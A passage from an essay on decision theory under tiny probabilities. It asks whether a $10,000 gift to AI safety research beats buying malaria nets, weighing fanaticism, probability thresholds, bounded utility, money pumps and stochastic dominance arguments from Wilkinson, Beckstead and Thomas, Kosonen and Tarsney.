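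This works only if many people are like the donor. If each $10,000 gift has a one in 10 billion chance of success, about 69,000 donors would have to give before their combined chance reached Condorcet's threshold, and her decision would have to be strong evidence of what nearly all of them will do. Perhaps a few hundred people, who read the same essays and worry about the same objections, are that similar to her. Kosonen concedes that evidential decision theory recommends not contributing when your choice isn't good evidence of what the others will do.

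Some philosophers think we can have reasons as members of a group. On a view Kosonen takes from Dietz (2016), the operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, even if they have never communicated, and each has a reason to do her part. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on that act. It must be uncertain whether the result will happen and whether enough people will act, and the result must depend partly on whether enough people do. A gift to AI safety could meet these conditions. But the donor can't work out from either view how strong her reason to give is, so she can't weigh it against the 2.5 lives she would save on average by buying nets.

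### Choices that one person makes over a lifetime

Adding up chances is easier to justify when they all belong to one person. Smith and Monton both think that a discounter should judge relevantly similar choices together. On this view, nobody can dismiss the risk of crossing a road by dividing the crossing into a hundred steps of negligible risk. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* likewise argues that a driver who decides about her seatbelt again at every mile should instead choose one policy based on the total risk.

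She can do this because she controls every mile. She also controls her future donations, but even combined they have only a small chance of averting a catastrophe. If she gives $10,000 a year to AI safety for forty years, and each gift has a one in 10 billion chance of averting one, her overall chance is about one in 250 million. That is less than a thousandth of Condorcet's threshold.

She can get further only by including other people's gifts, and Monton's argument gives her no reason to. He complains in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who chase every long shot will very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. That worry is about how one person's life goes, so it is a reason to add up all the bets in that life, but not to include bets that strangers make.

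In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also starts from a series of choices but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that when we consider the larger series a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. The usual reason is that good and bad luck even out over a long series, but with a one in 10 billion chance, that would take billions of independent gifts.

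Repeating a bet makes it safer only if the total chance of winning becomes large. In a dialogue that Kosonen wrote for her thesis, Satan offers to flip a coin. Heads means bliss for humanity on an unimaginable number of planets, and tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. He will repeat the offer every fifty years, 20 million times in all. The coin is so biased that the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros), but the prize is large enough that accepting always has the higher expected value. Someone who accepts every time will almost certainly get a billion years of torture.

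### Thresholds and expected value

A donor who maximises expected value without ignoring small probabilities needs none of these principles. In the asteroid case, she multiplies the chance that her shot makes the difference by the lives at stake. If nobody else fires, the shot saves about 8,300 present lives in expectation. If all the others fire, it still saves 0.4 lives in expectation, so she should fire unless doing so means giving up something worth more than 0.4 lives. This is also the usual argument for voting.

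She does have to estimate her own chance correctly. Gregory Lewis points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that you are very unlikely to add the signature that makes a petition succeed, or to be the vegan whose choice makes farmers produce less meat. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that such acts are still worthwhile. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25. A customer has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order, but the order would be for 25 chickens, so buying one chicken makes the shop order one more on average.

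Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold food and farmers plan far ahead, so one purchase may have much less than a one-in-25 chance of changing an order for 25 birds. In that case, the average effect of all purchases is a poor guide to the effect of one more. Nefsky replies to Kagan that some collective harms may have no trigger at all, because no single act ever makes a noticeable difference.

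Nefsky's point matters less for an existential catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't, but Budolfson's applies directly. The earlier estimate for a $10,000 gift assumed a one in 20 chance that it leads a charity to hire another researcher. If the charity already has two years of savings and is short of good candidates, the gift might only add to the savings. Its chance of leading to another hire could then be one in 200, which would make its expected effect a tenth of what the average suggests.

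### When small chances add up

If *n* attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A million independent attempts, each with a one in a million chance of success, have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But a million payments to one mugger all depend on whether he is honest, so they are no more likely to succeed than a single payment.

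Most real projects fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a problem can be solved by effort. If it can, each project has an independent one in 10,000 chance of solving it. Each project's overall chance is again one in a million. The table shows the effect of adding projects.

| Number of attempts | Independent attempts | Attempts at a problem that has a 1% chance of being solvable | Payments to one mugger |
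|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.0001% |

In the middle column, the first 10,000 projects achieve most of what is possible, and the last 900,000 achieve almost nothing. Someone looking at a single project couldn't tell which column it belonged to, because they all start with the same chance.

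AI safety work belongs somewhere in the middle. Its total chance of preventing a catastrophe can't exceed the chance that one is coming and that more effort would prevent it. On Wiblin's illustrative figures for superintelligence and for solving the safety problem, all the research combined has at most a 3% chance of doing so. If current methods turn out to be useless on much more capable systems, thousands of projects will fail together.

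Funders can raise this limit by supporting approaches that don't depend on the same assumptions. Technical safety research and an international agreement to stop the most dangerous training runs could each succeed even if the other failed. But some problems would defeat both. For example, if companies and governments are determined to race, they may ignore an expensive safety method as readily as a treaty.

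A 3% limit is far above every proposed threshold, which matters to people who judge a bet by the whole effort it belongs to. They think a small share of a large project will inevitably have a small chance of making the difference, and that the bet is Pascalian only if the project itself has a tiny chance of success. This is a natural way to distinguish AI safety from Pascal's mugging.

Funders are on course to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, the equivalent of 185,000 gifts of $10,000. If each gift lowered the risk by one in 10 billion, together they would lower it by one in 54,000. Using the more recent estimate of $1.2 million for a one-in-a-million reduction, they would lower it by about one in 650. Neither probability is remote by the standards of public safety. However, both calculations assume that every gift achieves as much as the average one.

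### The average dollar and the last dollar

Shulman and Thornley explain why this assumption is usually wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk by half a percentage point. If the country already has one, adding the other lowers the risk by only a quarter of a point, because there is less risk left to remove.

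The two measures together remove 0.75 points, an average of 0.375 each, but the second removes only 0.25. Shulman and Thornley expect the same pattern across all catastrophe prevention, and they expect governments to choose the most effective measures first. They therefore argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much safety as one that cared above all about future generations, because the second government's extra spending would reduce risk only slightly.

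A donor who estimates her effect by dividing a programme's success by its budget will therefore usually overestimate it. Sometimes, though, the last missing part of a programme is worth more than the average part. A test that reliably detects dangerous AI models may achieve little if companies can ignore the result, and a law against releasing dangerous models may achieve little if nobody can identify them. Once either exists, adding the other could provide most of the benefit. A donor who finds the missing part can therefore have more effect than the average, though she needs to know the field well to recognise it.

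Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year. It is now $1.85 billion, so some of the cheap opportunities they had in mind have probably gone, and a government programme would use up more of them. If each doubling of spending achieves the same amount, an extra $1 billion a year from the government would make each private dollar about a third less effective.

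A donor who finds the case for the programme convincing might therefore do better to campaign for it than to fund a small part of it. Suppose $10 million of campaigning would raise the chance of a $10 billion AI programme by one percentage point, and the programme would lower the risk by one in 10,000. Each $10,000 spent on the campaign would then lower the risk by one in a billion, ten times as much as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for a direct gift. She would still need evidence that campaigning would raise the programme's chances by that much.

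## A gift to speculative physics: is it a mistake to follow long odds?

If a donor checks her estimates and finds that the case for a gift still rests on a tiny chance of doing a vast amount of good, whether giving would be a mistake depends on how much such chances should count. Philosophers study this question with cases far stranger than AI safety, in which they can stipulate the odds and argue only about the choice.

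### Dyson's Wager

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. One would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death. The other does research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that positronium could store and process information, and that a computation could go on forever with a finite supply of energy if it hibernated from time to time. The universe probably doesn't have the structure this requires. But there is a tiny chance that it does and that your $2,000 would make the research succeed, bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence.

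Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager. Even if the chance of success is one in $10^{100}$, the research has the higher expected value. The same is true if the nets would save a billion people, or if the prize is a large enough finite number of lives. Wilkinson's own intuition is that the research can't be the better choice, but he accepts that it is because he thinks every way of avoiding fanaticism leads to something worse. His arguments don't assume that we should maximise expected value, so they also apply to people who reject that theory.

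### The devil's trades

One argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell it as a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and takes away only 0.1% of your remaining chance. The number of trades that brings your chance down to one in 10 billion is

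$$n = \frac{\ln(10^{10})}{-\ln(0.999)} \approx 23{,}000$$

By then you have exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a one in 10 billion chance of $10^{23{,}000}$ years, and you will almost certainly die tonight. The series of trades looks terrible, even though each trade looked excellent. (Beckstead and Thomas continue to 50,000 trades, which leave a chance below one in $10^{21}$.)

You could accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.

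You could refuse one of the trades. This is called timidity, the view that at some point no larger payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million accepts the first 13,808 trades and refuses the next, although it offers ten times as many years for almost the same chance. By then she has already given up a guaranteed year of life for about a one in a million chance of surviving the night, so her threshold hasn't kept her from accepting long odds.

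Or you could say each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first. This denies transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who pays a little for each trade, and then pays to get her original ticket back, ends up where she started with less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think a reader could reasonably take the idea more seriously after seeing the problems with the other two options.

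Timidity also goes wrong at less extreme odds. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of switching on a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. This is surely an improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine saves $10^{1003}$ lives if it works and nobody if it doesn't. A timid theory can imply that the original machine was at least as good, because the overall chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. But then it also implies that at least one modification was not an improvement, even though each one almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

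### Wilkinson's argument from the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thinks a person might be able to accept refusing one of the devil's trades. He gives more weight to two other problems for people who reject fanaticism.

One problem concerns scale. If one option is better than another, it should still be better when we multiply everything at stake by the same number. Suppose a donor never values a one in 10 billion chance more than saving 2.5 lives, however large the prize. She might prefer the chance to saving one life for certain. But if we triple the stakes on both sides, she has to prefer saving three lives for certain, even though only the scale has changed. She can avoid this by treating all chances below a threshold as worthless, but then she prefers a trivial benefit with a probability just above the threshold to an astronomical one with a probability just below it.

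Wilkinson considers the other problem worse. It relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you care about the total value of everything that ever happens, including events in the Indus Valley civilisation over 3,000 years ago. You can't change those events, but you don't know how good they were, so they add to your uncertainty about the total. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, including it can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure thing that it didn't dominate before.

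You should therefore take the long shot. But suppose you could spend years studying the Indus Valley and find out exactly how much value it contained. With that uncertainty gone, a person who rejects fanaticism would again say that the long shot is no better, whatever the answer turned out to be. So that person knows what they would conclude after the research but isn't allowed to conclude it now. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and finds the result more absurd than fanaticism.

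### The case against fanaticism

Many people reject fanaticism simply because of what it recommends. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives an example in which you can guarantee hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness on Earth. A fanatic would give this up for a one in $10^{100}$ chance of a sufficiently better future, with immediate annihilation otherwise.

Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that is wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that is wrong one time in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that one in 10 billion is the same as zero. They are weaker evidence against treating one in $10^{100}$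 as zero, because the differences people ignored in the experiments clearly mattered.

Bradley Monton objects that a human life is too short for very long shots to pay off. Wilkinson agrees that this matters when you are choosing for yourself, but replies that in moral choices we care about how the whole world goes, which depends on countless people. He argues that if they all maximised expected value, even their long shots would eventually succeed. At odds of one in $10^{100}$, that would take an enormous number of people, and a donor still controls only her own gift. Wilkinson admits that his reply isn't decisive.

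Fanaticism also has a problem with a gamble called St Petersburg. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

which is infinite, although the gamble always pays a finite amount. Someone who maximises expected value without limit therefore thinks the gamble is better than every result it could have. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general have this problem with some gamble of the same kind, even if they don't use expected value.

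Suppose she holds a ticket for one St Petersburg gamble, and a dealer holds a ticket for another. Before anyone plays, the tickets are equally good. Once she has played hers, she will pay a fee to swap her winnings for the dealer's ticket, however much she has won. She then has an unplayed ticket just like her first one, and less money. She knew in advance that she would prefer the dealer's ticket whatever she learned, but she had no reason to prefer it at the start. According to the Indology Objection, people who reject fanaticism are inconsistent in the same kind of way.

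The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell criticises the Indology Objection and a similar argument in which Beckstead and Thomas use distant galaxies instead of ancient civilisations. He argues that the general principles behind such arguments conflict with other plausible ones once there is no limit on how good or bad things can be. If he is right, fanatics must give up some attractive principles too. The Indology Objection still identifies a problem with rejecting fanaticism, but it doesn't show that this problem is worse than the problems with accepting it.

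Recklessness has a further drawback in cases with infinite payoffs, such as Dyson's Wager. A reckless person has to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. They imagine people in the distant future who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that an infinite payoff is impossible. These people could build a utopia, but if they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on a search they expect to fail. Even today, an infinity-obsessed person's main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give them infinite value, and the pain of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

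### A limit on how good things can be

A person can avoid fanaticism without ignoring any probability by adopting bounded utility, which sets an upper limit on value. Each additional life or happy year then eventually counts for less than the one before. This also solves the St Petersburg problem, because the value of the payoffs can't keep doubling.

Suppose the limit applies to the good a donor does and equals *M* lives. A one in 10 billion chance is then worth at most *M* divided by 10 billion lives. Shivani, the donor in Kosonen's example, could save 2.5 lives with nets, so AI safety could be the better choice only if *M* is above 25 billion.

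A commenter in *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* finds a limit somewhat plausible for choices about your own life, but not for moral ones. This distinction is reasonable, because you may care less about your thousandth happy year than your tenth, but a child with malaria loses just as much no matter how many other people are doing well.

A limit also leads to strange choices at ordinary odds. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10 billion extra years of happy life take you extremely close to the limit. A coin toss will give you either those years or an hour of misery. You can increase the prize to $10^{80}$ years by accepting one more second of misery if you lose. If the limit is close enough, you should refuse, because the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

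Economists and philosophers usually apply the limit to how good the whole outcome is, which changes the answer for Shivani. Tarsney points out that a gift to reduce existential risk only slightly shifts the odds between two outcomes that are both already fairly likely. He argues that bounded utility isn't necessarily less fanatical than expected value about such shifts.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a future with *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 100 billion), so it can never exceed 1. If humanity survives, there will be $10^{14}$ lives and the value will be 0.999. If it doesn't, the 8.3 billion people now alive will be the last, and the value will be about 0.08. Lowering the risk by one in 10 billion is worth about $9 \times 10^{-11}$. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, saving 2.5 people with nets is worth about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, because the world will probably be so close to the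 limit that a few more lives hardly count. Even with a limit on value, the AI gift is over 4,000 times as good as the nets.

A donor who believes in a limit may not be certain of it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who treats doubts about moral theories like doubts about facts, by taking a weighted average of the values the theories assign. If she gives even 1% weight to a theory with no limit, the average has no limit either, and she has to act as a fanatic when the prize is large enough. They think this could equally be a reason to reject that way of averaging.

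### A money pump against the discounter

Kosonen argues in her thesis that people who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps. A coin toss can push a chance below the threshold, and its result can lift it back above. In an invented example, a donor ignores chances below one in a million and compares two prizes. The safe prize saves one life for certain. The risky prize has a one in 600,000 chance of saving a billion lives. She prefers the risky prize, since its chance is above her threshold and it saves about 1,700 lives on average.

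1. She holds a ticket that pays the risky prize if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Her overall chance of saving the billion is one in 1.2 million, so she treats the ticket as worthless.
2. Before the toss, a dealer offers to replace the risky prize with the safe one for $100. She would then have a 50% chance of saving a life, so she pays.
3. If the coin lands heads, the dealer offers to swap the safe prize for the risky one for another $100. The chance is one in 600,000 again, so she pays.

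She ends up with the prize on her original ticket and is $200 poorer. If the coin lands tails, she has nothing and is $100 poorer. Either way, she would have been better off refusing both offers.

A donor who sees the second offer coming can refuse the first, but looking ahead doesn't always keep her from wasting money. Suppose her ticket lets her choose either prize if the coin lands heads. Before the toss she wants the safe prize, but she knows that after heads she will choose the risky one. So she would pay $100 to have the dealer remove the risky prize, even though she could get the safe one free by choosing it later.

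Her best defence is to make a plan before the toss and keep to it afterwards. This resembles Smith and Monton's advice to judge similar choices together, but it requires her to turn down a prize she prefers at that point. Kosonen concludes that the pump makes discounting less plausible. The pump doesn't show that the discounter should become a fanatic, since the dealer with the St Petersburg tickets can exploit fanatics too. Someone who maximises expected utility, with an upper limit on utility, avoids both pumps.

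### Tarsney's middle position

In an earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), Tarsney proposes a rule that requires many bets with high expected value but not the most extreme ones. An option is permissible unless another option stochastically dominates it. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second pays nothing on heads, but it gives you the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of $2, so it stochastically dominates the first and you should choose it. Hardly anyone disagrees with this. But on its own, the rule rules out very few options. It doesn't require you to choose a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 51% chance of saving 10.

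The rule demands more of a person who cares about the total value of the world and doesn't know what that total is. In Tarsney's example, a gamble saves two lives if a coin lands heads and costs one life if it lands tails. Pick any level of total value, and measure how far the rest of the world is from it in lives:

- If the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives, the gamble reaches the level when the coin lands heads.
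- If the rest of the world is at the level or less than one life above it, the gamble drops the total below the level when the coin lands tails.

The first range is twice as wide as the second. If your uncertainty is spread so evenly that no total is more than twice as likely as any other within three lives of it, the gamble makes the total more likely to reach any given level. It therefore stochastically dominates doing nothing, and you have to accept it.

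Long shots need much more background uncertainty. Very high and very low totals also have to remain fairly likely, so an ordinary bell curve isn't enough. Wilkinson gives a rule for one suitable family of distributions. The long shot dominates, for a large enough prize, if the spread of your uncertainty is at least as large as the sure good divided by the chance of success. (The spread here is half the width of the range that contains the middle 50% of the probability.) For Shivani, the spread has to be

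$$\frac{2.5}{10^{-10}} = 25 \text{ billion lives}$$

This is modest uncertainty for someone who includes the whole universe in her total. Tarsney argues that a reasonable person will be very uncertain about that total, since nobody knows how many planets have life. A chance of $10^{-30}$ would need a spread of $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ lives. Dyson's Wager at one in $10^{100}$ would need $10^{100}$ lives even to compete with saving one person. If Shivani's uncertainty is narrower than that, she may choose either option.

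According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's estimates imply that people must accept long shots with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably much lower. A one in 10 billion chance is ten times smaller than the first figure, but probably still within the range they must accept. If it is, and if $10^{14}$ future lives are at stake, Shivani has to choose AI safety over nets. This applies only if she cares about the total amount of good. If she cares instead about the good she does herself, she can ignore the rest of the universe, and then neither gift dominates the other.

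The Indology Objection also applies to this view. Shivani has to choose AI safety because she doesn't know how many distant planets have life, but if she found out, she would be free to buy nets. Tarsney accepts that background uncertainty can change what a person ought to do. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he again prefers a middle position. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor anti-fanatical ones, and that a person can reasonably have no settled preference between a sure good and a very long shot.

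### What each view says about one in 10 billion

The table shows how these views apply to Shivani's choice, assuming that the one in 10 billion estimate is correct and that her gift can't cause harm.

| View | AI safety or nets? |
|---|---|
| Expected value without a limit | AI safety, if more than 25 billion lives are at stake |
| Ignoring chances below a threshold | Nets on Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but on Monton's she can't ignore the chance |
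| Bounded utility, with a limit on the good she does | Nets, if the limit is worth less than 25 billion lives |
| Bounded utility, with a limit on the value of the world | Often AI safety, because a few more lives add little to a world near the limit |
| Denying transitivity | Either, since a series of small steps can't settle the question |
| Stochastic dominance | Probably AI safety, if she cares about total value and enough lives are at stake |

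A fanatic also has to compare AI safety with even longer shots. If positronium research offers any chance of infinitely many lives, the $10^{14}$ lives that an AI catastrophe might prevent no longer affect her choice, and she should fund whatever most raises the chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may often be work that helps humanity survive, since a surviving humanity is better placed to look for such a payoff. She would then fund AI safety after all, but for a reason few donors would give.

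Another response is to stop using the theory when the numbers become too large. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that we can reject a formal theory when it gives bad results and decide without one, as people did for most of history. This is a sensible reaction to the devil's offer of $10^{23{,}000}$ years, but it helps less with Shivani's gift, which can compete with nets at far smaller stakes.
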